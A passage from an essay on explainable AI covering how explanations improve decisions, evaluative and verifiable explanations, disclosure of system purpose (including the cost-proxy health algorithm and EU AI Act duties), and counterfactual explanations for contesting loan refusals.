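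### When the user cannot see the input

Proposition 1 no longer applies if the user lacks the input. Suppose the doctor never sees the scans and only learns which patients a system has flagged. It flags 50 of the 100. These are the 40 with suspicious scans and 10 others, flagged because the system misclassified smudges on their scans as shadows. If she orders biopsies for all 50, she scores about 0.58. An explanation that shows what the system reacted to would let her leave out the 10 and score 0.62, so even an ideal reasoner would benefit. Showing her the scans would work at least as well in theory, though a busy doctor might do better with the explanation.

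Often the user also has information that the model lacks, for instance because she is a doctor who has examined the patient. Researchers rarely have a record of this private information, so Guo and colleagues use people's decisions as a stand-in for it. If an ideal reasoner who has the model's input does better after also seeing the doctor's decisions, the doctor must know something that isn't in the input.

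They also tried the framework on auditing, where the unknown fact concerns the model itself. They trained one language model on toxic internet comments and another on non-toxic ones. Given a prompt and its continuation, a judge had to decide whether the model that wrote the continuation had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations described between one and five of the most important features that a sparse autoencoder found. For an ideal reasoner, three descriptions carried nearly all the available information. The actual judge made little use of it, doing no better with one or two descriptions than with none, and only 2 to 4 percentage points better with three to five.

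That judge was another language model, Qwen3-14B, so the result may not hold for human auditors. The assumption behind Proposition 1 can also fail in an audit. Two models can produce the same text from different internal states, so an explanation drawn from those states may contain information that nobody could infer from the text.

### Evidence in place of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) thinks it matters a great deal to people whether a system recommends a biopsy or lists the points for and against one. It would make no difference to an ideal reasoner who had the scan. Miller imagines two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always says what you should do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise.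 Miller thinks most explainable AI resembles Bluster and should instead resemble Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

He objects to recommendations because people fixate on them. Someone who distrusts the system gets no help with the options she prefers, while someone who trusts it may stop looking for alternatives. Even an explanation of why the system chose A over B only supports A, without giving the best case for B or comparing B with C.

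Miller sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without choosing among them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the lesion's location on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding as evidence in favour, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then look at the other two diagnoses before making the decision herself.

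When Miller described the two friends at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but people do not always make their best decisions with the adviser they like most. A study he cites of trainee anaesthetists is better evidence for his proposal. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The most successful trainees quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. The study supports showing people the evidence against their own view, but it less clearly supports the idea that a system should avoid suggesting an answer for them to test.

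Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where people have time to explore. He accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made at scale, which probably include most consumer loans. He also admits that the approach takes more mental effort, and that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too. Experiments so far have had mixed results. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that providing evidence improved accuracy, while *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no significant improvement and little engagement with the evidence. In a related test with 228 critical care physicians, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) found that a single recommendation led to better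 decisions than a list of treatments to avoid.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld judge an explanation by whether it lets the user verify the advice. Suppose a system's answer is that a maze has a path through it. Without an explanation, you would have to solve the maze yourself or trust the answer. If the system draws the path, you can trace it in seconds and will notice if it goes through a wall. The person and the system together can then do better than either alone, even if the system is wrong more often than the person. Computer science has a similar class of problems, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

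Most explanations of AI advice do not let the user check it. A system may highlight the words that made it classify a film review as positive, but the review may turn negative in a sentence that the system did not highlight. Highlighting works well for a question such as where Einstein was born, because a sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm the answer. Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, faithfulness matters much less than verifiability. An explanation that has nothing to do with how the system found its answer can still be useful if it lets the user check that answer. Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations*, a page of design guidance, adopts their idea but warns that it can backfire and advises designers to test it with real users.

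Verification is often partial. A drawn path that hits a wall does not prove that the maze has no solution. If the user wants to know which of three exits is closest, Fok and Weld expect a path to the recommended exit to help little, whereas the shortest paths to all three would let the user compare them. Nobody can verify today that a loan applicant will default next year, so explanations would have little to offer in lending if verification were the only way they could help.

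Guo and colleagues reply that verifiability matches usefulness only when an explanation directly reveals the true state. An explanation may instead help because of how it relates to the prediction and to what the user already knows. Suppose a doctor sees that the model based its warning on a label at the edge of the scan. This gives her a reason to ignore the model and rely on her own examination, even though it does not tell her whether the patient is ill. Even a general statement about the model's accuracy could help in this way.

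Fok and Weld partly anticipated this. They accept that an explanation can expose an obvious flaw, such as a lung cancer model that highlights something outside the lung, but they think this is rare. Models often make mistakes for plausible reasons. They can also reach a correct answer for a bad reason, and a user who spots the bad reason may then reject the answer. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often explanations help without letting users verify the answer. Guo and colleagues are right that verification is not strictly necessary, but the maze fits their framework well. An ideal reasoner who can see the maze does not need the drawn path, but the path helps everyone else because tracing a path is much easier than finding one. If designers can offer an easy check like this, it is probably a safer choice than an explanation that users have to interpret.

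### Purposes without an agreed score

All these proposals assume that there is a decision to improve and a way to score it. But an applicant may think that the bank owes her reasons as a matter of respect, even if she will do nothing with them, and there is no agreed way to score respect. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) distinguishes arguments for explanation based on outcomes from those based on fair procedure. It concludes that we should avoid systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check the outputs. A bank that adopted such a system could still score very well on its own utility function.

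Some disagreements about utility have a technical solution. In the biopsy example, the score of 0.5 for doing nothing reflects how bad a needless biopsy is, and doctors could reasonably choose another number. With 0.3, the scan would be worth 0.10. With 0.1, it would be worth nothing, because even patients with clear scans should then have a biopsy. Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value for every such threshold and reporting the lowest. For this scan the lowest value is zero, which alone is not very informative. Comparing explanations is more useful, because one that does at least as well as another at every threshold is at least as good for everyone, however they weigh the two kinds of error.

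This does not work for respect, because no fact the officer is uncertain about would settle what respect requires. The best answer is probably to claim less for the framework. Anyone who says that explanations improve decisions should be able to name the decision and say how to score it. A bank that explains refusals because it thinks it owes people reasons has made no such claim, and an experiment in which its officers decide no better would not undermine its reason for explaining. The experiment could still show that the explanations make officers decide worse, which the bank would want to know. The framework does cover some of what applicants want. An applicant considering an appeal has her own decision to make, and an explanation can improve it, but her utility function will differ from the bank's.

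### What clinicians want to know

Clinicians seem to care mostly about the decision. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians said it was more important to know how to interpret an output and act on it than to know how the model worked inside. They wanted to know the system's limits, which patients it suited, and how much weight to give it against their own judgement. The AI experts focused more on technical details and performance figures. Some participants also saw limited value in a system that only reproduced clinical reasoning from the same variables, which is close to the idea of human-complementary value.

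Some clinicians who had no formal training on a system learned about it by experimenting. One described entering an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how a fitter patient would respond to treatment. This is a sensible way to explore the model, but the result reflects the 70-year-olds in the training data, who may differ from a fit 80-year-old in ways that matter for the treatment.

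The interviews took place in 2024, and all eight clinicians worked in specialised or academic hospitals. The interviewer showed them examples of model documentation, which may have steered the conversation towards the kind of information it contains. What clinicians ask for may not improve their decisions. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians wanted AI to confirm their choices in routine cases covered by guidelines, but preferred concrete statistics about patients in complex cases. If they would have made the same choices in the routine cases anyway, the confirmation has no value in Guo and colleagues' sense, although it may reassure them.

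Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, propose using language models to explain why a recommendation makes sense, instead of how the system arrived at it. In their example, a hospital system recommends a lower dose of a patient's blood pressure medicine. SHAP gives +0.12 for her age, −0.08 for her recent blood pressure and +0.15 for her kidney tests. They would replace these numbers with a sentence saying that her blood pressure has been consistently good and that her kidneys show some decline. A doctor can check both claims against the patient's records, which is an advantage. But if positive numbers favour the reduction, her blood pressure counted against it, yet the sentence gives it as the first reason in favour. The sentence also leaves out her age, which had a larger share than her blood pressure. It might help the doctor choose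 a good dose, but the doctor would be wrong to treat it as an account of what the system did.

An earlier analysis of the Dutch interviews, *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), found that clinicians wanted to know whose data the developers had used, so that they could compare those patients with their own. They also wanted specific warnings about misuse. The paper mentions INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk of recurrence for breast cancer patients who have already completed treatment. Users applied it to the choice of initial treatment and got inadequate recommendations. In any of these cases, a SHAP chart could have been entirely faithful to the model without showing that the tool was wrong for the decision.

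## Explanation as evidence that a system serves its intended purpose

A doctor who uses INFLUENCE, the breast cancer tool, for the wrong decision will get poor advice, no matter how well she understands its calculations. Some writers conclude that the most important things to know about a system are what it is for and how well it works for that purpose. On this view, an explanation should give evidence that the system serves its intended purpose.

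### Goals and results

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that no software is wholly inscrutable, because somebody built it for a purpose and decided it was fit for use. A bank's staff may be unable to follow the arithmetic of their loan model, but the bank can state its reasons for choosing that model, for deciding what it should predict and for accepting a certain rate of error. If applicants cannot learn those reasons, Kroll blames the bank's power over applicants, not the complexity of the technology.

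He borrows a distinction from logic. We can define a collection by a rule, such as "positive even numbers below ten", or by listing its members: 2, 4, 6 and 8. Similarly, we can understand software *intensionally*, through its goals and design, or *extensionally*, through its inputs, outputs and effects.

Evidence about a system's design includes documents that record who set its requirements, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. It also includes tests, since they specify what the software is supposed to do. In safety-critical fields, engineers also write an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended.

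Evidence about a system's results comes from measuring them. ProPublica's journalists found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll notes that this gap follows mathematically because arrest rates differed by race and the designers required a given score to mean the same risk for everyone. An explanation of one defendant's score could not have revealed the gap, which is a difference in error rates between groups.

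A reviewer needs both kinds of evidence. Outsiders rarely see design documents, and designers can't foresee everything that will happen when people use a system. Audits can expose harm, but they may not uncover the mechanism behind it.

Sometimes a reviewer also needs to look inside the model. Kroll imagines a credit model that has learned that well-dressed borrowers tend to be good risks. Nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and an applicant could borrow a suit, so he thinks reviewers should reject the model. If clothing is a labelled input, reviewers can find it in the list of inputs. If the model works from photographs, they would need something like LIME, which showed that a supposed wolf detector was relying on snow in the background.

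Kroll admits that developers too often apply a learning program to data without considering what it should capture, and he calls this malpractice. His claim that we can understand every system through its purpose is therefore partly a demand on developers. If a system is badly documented, there may be very little to read about its purpose.

### Design publicity

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2019), in *Transparency As Design Publicity*, build on Kroll's approach by setting out what an organisation should make public about an algorithm. One of their examples is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. Its owners should publish:

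- **The goal, and why it is worth pursuing.** The owners want to prevent an attack without turning away too many ordinary fans.
- **How the designers turned the goal into something measurable.** If they trained the system to maximise the share of correct identifications, they treated turning away an innocent fan as exactly as bad as admitting a terrorist.
- **How well the system achieves the goal, and how the designers tested this.** Good results on well-lit, high-resolution pictures may not carry over to a crowd on a winter evening.

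Someone could object to each item. A security expert could argue that admitting a terrorist is far worse than annoying a fan, and a civil rights group could ask whose faces are in the database.

Counterfactual explanations give people much less basis for challenging a decision. An applicant who learns that she would have got the loan with a higher income has to take for granted that the bank should judge people by income. She also can't tell whether the model disadvantages one racial group through a stand-in such as postcode. A counterfactual can also misleadingly suggest discrimination. It might show that an otherwise identical applicant of another race would have got the loan, although the designers included race to make the model's errors more equal between groups.

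Loi and colleagues go further and claim that a justified system, consistently applied, justifies each of its decisions, including the mistaken ones. They rely on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that the shares people end up with are just if they result from just institutions. In *Transparency as design publicity*, an algorithm's design goals take the place of Rawls's principles of justice, and its measured performance shows whether it meets those goals. On this view, a bank could be justified in refusing a loan to an applicant who would have repaid it.

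That is plausible for errors that nobody could reasonably have avoided. It is less plausible if the bank knows its model does badly for recent immigrants and applies it to them anyway, because consistency would then only ensure that the same fault affects all of them.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

A widely used American health-care algorithm used a poor measure of its goal. Hospitals and insurers relied on it to choose patients with complex health needs for programmes that would give them extra attention. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied its scores for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3 per cent.

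The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Although sick people usually cost more, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients.

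The algorithm worked well as a predictor of cost, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. In a simulation, replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

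Suppose two patients, one white and one Black, have the same five chronic illnesses. The white patient's care cost $9,000 last year and the Black patient's cost $7,200, so the Black patient gets a lower score. A perfectly faithful explanation would list his lower spending and his smaller number of procedures. It would not mention race, because race was not an input. His doctor could check every item against his records, find no errors, and conclude that he was the healthier of the two.

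She would have needed to ask what risk the score measured to suspect the fault. If someone had told her it was the risk of being expensive to treat, she might have wondered whether that was the same as being ill. The researchers confirmed the fault by comparing the scores with separate measures of health, which they could do without examining how the model worked.

In Loi and colleagues' terms, the most useful disclosure would have been that the algorithm used cost as its measure. Performance figures could have reassured people, because the algorithm predicted costs accurately for both Black and white patients. Obermeyer and his co-authors worked with the manufacturer to change the measure to a combination of predicted cost and health, which removed 84 per cent of the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients who had the same scores.

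An insurer might object that it bought the algorithm to control spending, in which case predicting cost was not a mistake. People could still criticise the insurer for giving extra care to expensive patients instead of ill ones, but they would be disputing the goal itself. This is a good reason to require organisations to state their goals publicly before anyone assesses the results.

Designers often use data collected for another purpose, so similar substitutions are common. Strandburg's *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* gives the example of a judge who wants to know whether a defendant would commit a serious crime before trial. The available data may instead record arrests for any crime, which are a loose and biased proxy.

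### Justification without motives

If people can find a fault like this without knowing how the model calculates, perhaps they can also justify a system without that knowledge. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) argues that they can. Post hoc methods are meant to give motivating reasons, which actually led to the output, but they usually fail to do so. A justification needs only normative reasons, which support the output. The paper concludes that we can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

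The main analogy is to an American appeals court. An appeals judge usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are legally sound. She may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, is too favourable to the police, but she reviews his written reasons and does not try to discover his real motives.

They apply the same approach to Tom, a patient whom an algorithm has placed low in a queue for kidney transplants. Tom could not tell from a list of feature attributions whether his place is fair. A justification would compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected years of healthy life with those of other patients. It might also rule out some considerations, such as race or religion, whatever the consequences.

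In an extreme version, the queue contains 50 healthy Black patients in their twenties and 50 white patients in their fifties who are in poor health. The algorithm puts all the white patients first, and Tom, who is Black, comes 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this result. They consider the possibility that the hospital assigned places by coin flips. They think a lottery would normally be wrong for allocating organs, but might be acceptable for urgently distributing scarce vaccines.

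The lottery is a problem for Babic and colleagues' argument. A coin flip can justify Tom's place only if somebody actually flipped a coin. So if a justification appeals to a fair procedure, we need to know how the decision was made, as well as whether there are good reasons for the result. Babic and colleagues allow justifications to appeal to the procedure, the outcomes or both, so they cannot dismiss the lottery as a special case.

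Another of their examples is a simple, transparent algorithm that allocates organs fairly, except that it lowers a patient's chance by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system does not always make it trustworthy. The example also shows why understanding is useful. An auditor who saw only who received organs would probably never think to compare patients by their cars, but anyone who read the rule would notice the penalty immediately.

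### When the reasons are invented

An organisation can also make up good reasons for a system it built for other purposes. An insurer might buy a cost model to save money and later tell regulators that the model finds patients in need. The father who wanted to watch football rationalised his children's early bedtime in the same way.

If the stated reasons for a system are good and the system really serves them, a hidden motive may not matter much. A father who sends his children to bed because they need sleep is giving a good reason, even if his real motive is to watch a football match. But a motive affects what people do next. The father will still want the children in bed by kick-off on a night when they are not tired, and an insurer that cares only about savings will keep its model when it learns that the model overlooks sick people. An organisation may also look at the results first and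 then pick whichever purpose fits them, in which case the justification could never count against the system.

Babic and colleagues warn that justifications can serve merely to placate people, but reply that a false justification at least commits the organisation to a claim that others can examine. In one of their examples, a health service decides to treat the sickest flu patients and finds that it has mostly treated white patients. It switches to treating the poorest, most of whom are Black, and the combined figures then look balanced. Babic and colleagues say the service should disclose the switch and the reason, which may itself need justifying. They also concede in a footnote that an appeals court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe.

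Courts sometimes reject a legitimate reason for a decision because it was not the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court reviewed a plan to ask about citizenship in the census. The commerce secretary said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. The record showed that he had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Court found that the evidence could have supported his decision, but it sent the matter back because his stated reason was contrived.

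That case depended on records, and organisations that use AI could keep similar ones. The simplest safeguard is to write down the purpose, the measure of success and the minimum acceptable performance before anyone sees the results. If the hospital had recorded that equal scores should mean equal illness, the gap between 4.8 and 3.8 would have been a clear failure. Dated design documents would show whether the stated purpose influenced the choice of model, and contracts and sales material could show whether the seller had promised something else. An independent auditor could then check the system against outcomes the organisation had not chosen.

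It is harder to keep years of documents, contracts and test results consistent with an invented purpose than to write one persuasive paragraph afterwards. Such records are still not foolproof evidence, because a purpose can be so vague that any result satisfies it, and staff who expect an audit may write documents to please the auditor.

American administrative law already imposes some of this discipline on government agencies, as Strandburg describes. An agency that proposes a regulation usually has to publish it with the supporting data and reasoning, then invite comments. When it issues the final version, it must answer major criticisms and explain why it rejected the alternatives. It must also explain any later change. If someone sues, a court takes a "hard look" at the record to see whether the agency reasoned carefully, so officials have an incentive to make rules they can defend. Strandburg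 proposes treating the design of a decision model in much the same way.

### Explaining the rules to the people who set them

Most debate about explanation concerns the person who receives a decision, but Strandburg is more interested in explanations among the people who design and run a decision system. She divides these people into agenda setters, who choose the system's goals; rulemakers, who turn the goals into criteria; and adjudicators, who apply the criteria to cases. At the bank, these are roughly the board, the credit-risk staff and their data scientists, and the loan officers. For government decisions, the public is the ultimate agenda setter.

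These people can explain much of what they need to tell one another even when they cannot explain the model. The credit-risk staff can say which parts of the decision they automated, what the model is meant to assess, which outcome serves as a proxy for that, which inputs the model uses and how officers should combine the score with other information. They can also record where the training data came from and how the model performed in tests.

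Strandburg argues that the law requires officials to give reasons precisely because people are inscrutable and prone to bias. This is a response to the common objection that demands for explanation overlook that human minds are black boxes too. Having to write reasons down can expose gaps and inconsistencies, and it gives others something to criticise, even though nobody expects the reasons to be a full record of the official's thoughts.

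She mostly agrees with Babic and colleagues up to this point, but she thinks that documents about a model's purpose and testing cannot fully replace a readable rule, because people who read a rule can imagine unusual cases in which it would fail. She cites a network for assessing pneumonia patients that did very well in tests. Researchers trained a readable model on the same data and found that it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients had done well only because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care. The network had presumably learned the same pattern, but its test results did not reveal it.

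A court can apply a legal limit on blood alcohol without knowing how the limit was chosen, because it leaves no room for judgement. But a judge who may depart from a recommended sentence can't sensibly decide whether to do so without knowing the basis for the recommendation. A loan officer who can overrule a model's score of 30 per cent is in the same position. It helps her to know that the model predicts default and has performed well on past loans, but she also needs to know whether the score already reflects the circumstance that worries her.

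Many organisations also face a practical obstacle because they buy their models under contracts that often restrict what the seller has to reveal. Strandburg would keep the training data confidential to protect people's privacy, but she would not let agencies sign away information about where the data came from or how well the model performed.

### Justifying a system to the public

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, thinks that governments owe their justifications to citizens, who should be able to reject a system and punish those responsible for it. She lists five things that an official could justify:

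1. the decision in an individual case;
2. the rule or algorithm behind it;
3. the choice of what the system should optimise;
4. how the developers trained it to do this, and how well it does;
5. its effects on different groups and on relations between them.

Counterfactuals and technical disclosures mostly explain the individual case and the algorithm. Pamuk instead wants a system-level justification, in which officials focus on the choice of target, the training and the social effects. They would have to defend their choices by appealing to political values such as fairness, which citizens can judge without understanding the mathematics.

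Pamuk's clearest example is a grading algorithm that did not use machine learning. In 2020, the UK cancelled A-levels, the exams that largely determine university places in England, because of the pandemic. The algorithm assigned grades using each school's past results, teachers' rankings of their students and the students' earlier exam results. According to Pamuk, almost 40 per cent of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered the biggest reductions.

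A counterfactual explanation might have been that one of these students would have got an A if her teachers had ranked her higher. That would have treated the grade as her own shortcoming and hidden the pattern across schools. A list of the algorithm's variables could have shown that school size mattered, but not whether it should have mattered. The government's own account was more revealing because it gave the aims behind the design, which were to prevent grade inflation and keep the national distribution close to that of previous years. People could then object that the government had protected the average at the expense of strong students in state schools.

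Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department both left their posts. Pamuk credits the system-level justifications with making this possible. They probably helped, but students could already compare their results with the grades they had expected and with their friends' results. In most uses of decision support, affected people can't make such comparisons, so they would depend much more on what officials chose to disclose. Pamuk also argues that the algorithm had broken no law and that the public judged its fairness by a political standard.

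The other case shows that a government can disclose a lot about a system without justifying much. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a screening tool that gives children a risk score after someone reports possible maltreatment. Staff combine the score with their own judgement to decide whether to send an investigator. The county published information about the method, commissioned outside evaluations and an ethics study, and let a researcher observe the screening centre.

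Experts who used this material disagreed about the tool. Its designers reported that it reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the scores and argued that staff had limited the harm by distrusting the scores. Still others thought the tool discriminated against poor families. Pamuk objects that county officials never defended their goals and trade-offs in a public forum that could reach the families most affected.

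A public justification could have established what the dispute was about. If the county had said how many needless investigations it would accept to find one more child in danger, families could have challenged that choice directly. The statistical dispute would have remained, and families might have found it no easier to judge than the experts did. The openness that Pamuk finds insufficient was still valuable, because without it outside researchers could not have contradicted the designers.

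### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends for it, including the specific context and conditions of use. A provider is, roughly, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

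The provider specifies a system's intended purpose in the instructions, technical documentation, and promotional and sales material. Including the sales material makes it harder for the provider to claim a different purpose later. For example, a company that advertises a tool for finding the sickest patients cannot easily tell a regulator that the tool was meant only to forecast costs.

The Act's main duties concern high-risk systems, which include those that assess people for credit, jobs and public benefits. Several depend on the intended purpose:

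- **Risk management (Article 9).** The provider must identify the risks of using the system for its intended purpose and evaluate those of foreseeable misuse. It must test the system against measures and thresholds that it has defined in advance and that suit the purpose.
- **Data (Article 10).** The provider must set out its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure.
- **Instructions (Article 13).** The provider must tell deployers the intended purpose, the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, it must also say how the system performs for particular groups.
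- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They should be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, resist relying on it automatically and overrule it.
- **Use (Article 26).** The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant to the intended purpose.

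The duty to state what the data measure would have required the health-care algorithm's provider to confront the difference between cost and need. The instructions could also have warned hospitals about this difference. But these duties inform deployers and regulators more than the public, so they fall short of what Loi and colleagues or Pamuk want. Article 86 of the Act separately covers explanations to affected people.

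Another weakness is that the provider chooses the system's intended purpose. A provider could declare that its system is meant to predict cost, and then report excellent accuracy. The duty to consider foreseeable misuse limits this tactic, because a provider should expect hospitals to treat a "risk score" as a measure of illness.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which legislators adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

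| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as credit, hiring and public benefits (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amending regulation also gives the declared purpose more weight in deciding which systems are high-risk. A part of a product can count as a "safety component" because its intended purpose, which the provider determines, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Functions meant only for convenience or efficiency do not qualify. But a provider cannot avoid the rules just by describing a dangerous part as a convenience, because the definition also covers any component whose failure would endanger people or property.

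Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". For supporters of enforcement, the treatment of existing systems may matter more than the delay. The Act will generally cover a high-risk system in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Once one unit is lawfully on the market, the provider can keep supplying others of the same type and model on the same terms. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not redesigned. Private lenders have no such deadline, so a bank that put a credit model into service in 2026 and never significantly redesigned it could stay outside these duties indefinitely.

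## Explanation as grounds for challenging or changing a decision

The documents that the AI Act requires would mostly reach organisations and regulators. An applicant who was refused a loan may never see them, and many writers think the bank owes her an explanation. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes an influential case for this in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She bases the right on an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means being able to present your interests to the people who make decisions about you and to pursue those interests within their institutions. This interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid.

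One of her examples is Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and applied for low-skilled service jobs. Employers' software rejected him because of his answers to a personality test, and the case led to a discrimination lawsuit. Without knowing that the test had counted against him, Behm could not have objected to it or sensibly decided where to apply next.

Critics reply that institutions rarely explain human decisions this fully, and that most applicants could not use the explanations. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) take both objections seriously, but point out that the usual alternative, having experts certify systems on everyone's behalf, gives applicants no way to act for themselves.

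### Contestation and recourse

If the applicant thinks the refusal was a mistake, she can contest it by asking the bank to reverse it. If she accepts it, she can seek recourse by changing her circumstances so that a later application succeeds. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) explain the difference in terms of repayment in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. An applicant who seeks recourse agrees that she would probably have defaulted and wants to become someone who would repay, while an applicant who contests the refusal says she would have repaid the loan.

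For recourse, the applicant needs to know about things she can change, such as her debts, but to contest a decision she often needs to know about things she cannot change and that should not have counted, such as her race. Huang and Grote conclude that one explanation can't be expected to serve both purposes. Advice to pay off a debt also implies that she was responsible for fixing the refusal, which is misleading if the bank discriminated against her.

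### How to compute a counterfactual explanation

The standard answer to a refused applicant is a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been €5,000 higher". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Their method searches for an imaginary applicant who gets the desired score and is otherwise as similar as possible to the real one.

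Let *x* be the applicant's features, *x*′ those of the imaginary applicant, *f* the bank's model and *y*′ the desired score. The method looks for the *x*′ that minimises

λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The squared term penalises a score that misses the target, and *d* penalises differences from the real application. The number λ sets the balance between them, and the method raises it until the score is close enough to the target. To calculate *d*, the method divides the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies among applicants and adds the results. Otherwise, an extra €100 of income would count as a bigger change than three missed payments.

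Suppose incomes typically differ from the median by €12,000, and loan amounts by €10,000. The applicant would have got the loan by earning €6,000 more or asking for €3,000 less. The distances are 0.5 and 0.3, so the method reports the smaller loan. It also tends to find explanations that change only a few features, which keeps them short.

Counterfactual explanations became popular partly because producing them only requires running the model. The method therefore works with any model, takes little computation and doesn't require a bank to publish its model's weights. The explanations are also easy to understand. Wachter and her co-authors hoped counterfactuals would help people understand decisions, contest them and get better ones in future.

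Most later work has concentrated on recourse. Researchers have limited counterfactuals to features that people can change, since nobody can act on "if you were three years younger". They have also tried to offer several options, because one applicant may find it easier to earn more and another to borrow less. Simple counterfactual methods ignore the way one change causes others. Far fewer researchers have asked when a counterfactual should persuade a bank to reverse its decision.

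### When a refusal is wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues first define what it means for a decision to be wrong. Suppose a bank lends only if the risk of default is below 20 per cent, and 100 applicants have the same features as the refused applicant.

- A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches the fact that the bank cares about. The bank should lend to those of the 100 who would repay and refuse the others.
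- A decision is *epistemically correct* if it follows from the true risk for people with these features. The bank should lend to all 100 if fewer than 20 of them would default, and otherwise to none.
- The actual decision depends on the model's estimate of the risk and on the data the bank holds, and either could be wrong.

If 30 of the 100 applicants would default, refusing them all is epistemically correct but normatively incorrect for the 70 who would have repaid. The bank accepted such errors when it chose its risk limit. An applicant who protests that she would have repaid is therefore probably right, but she can't prove it because the bank never made the loan.

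If only 15 of the 100 would default, the refusal breaks the bank's own rule. The bank should then accept the applicant's complaint, and it can do so without changing its policy. Freiesleben and colleagues focus on complaints like this because people settle most disputes by negotiation, not in court, and appealing to principles the other side already holds helps. They leave aside complaints that the policy itself is unfair, such as claims of discrimination.

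### An error somewhere nearby

The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas suggest that people can find errors by comparing explanations with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this idea on a model trained on 800 German credit records. The model refused one applicant who asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382. LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one case, also showed that asking for more money improved her chances.

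Two applications from the same person for almost the same amount should normally get the same answer, so if the model approves one and refuses the other, one of those decisions is wrong. But the wrong decision may be the approval, in which case the bank should have refused both applications.

A constructed example in the paper shows how this can happen. Each applicant has a single feature between 0 and 1, which equals her true probability of repaying, and the lender approves anyone the model estimates to be above 0.5. The model mistakenly doubles the probability for applicants whose true probability is below 0.5. An applicant at 0.20 therefore gets an estimate of 0.40 and is correctly refused, while one at 0.26 gets 0.52 and is wrongly approved. The refused applicant can truthfully say that a slightly different application would have succeeded, but this gives the lender no reason to approve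 hers.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other methods:

- **LIME.** If LIME fits the model well and a feature pushes the score in the wrong direction, the model's estimate must be wrong for someone similar to the applicant. This is weaker evidence than a counterfactual gives, because the estimate can be wrong without changing anyone's decision.
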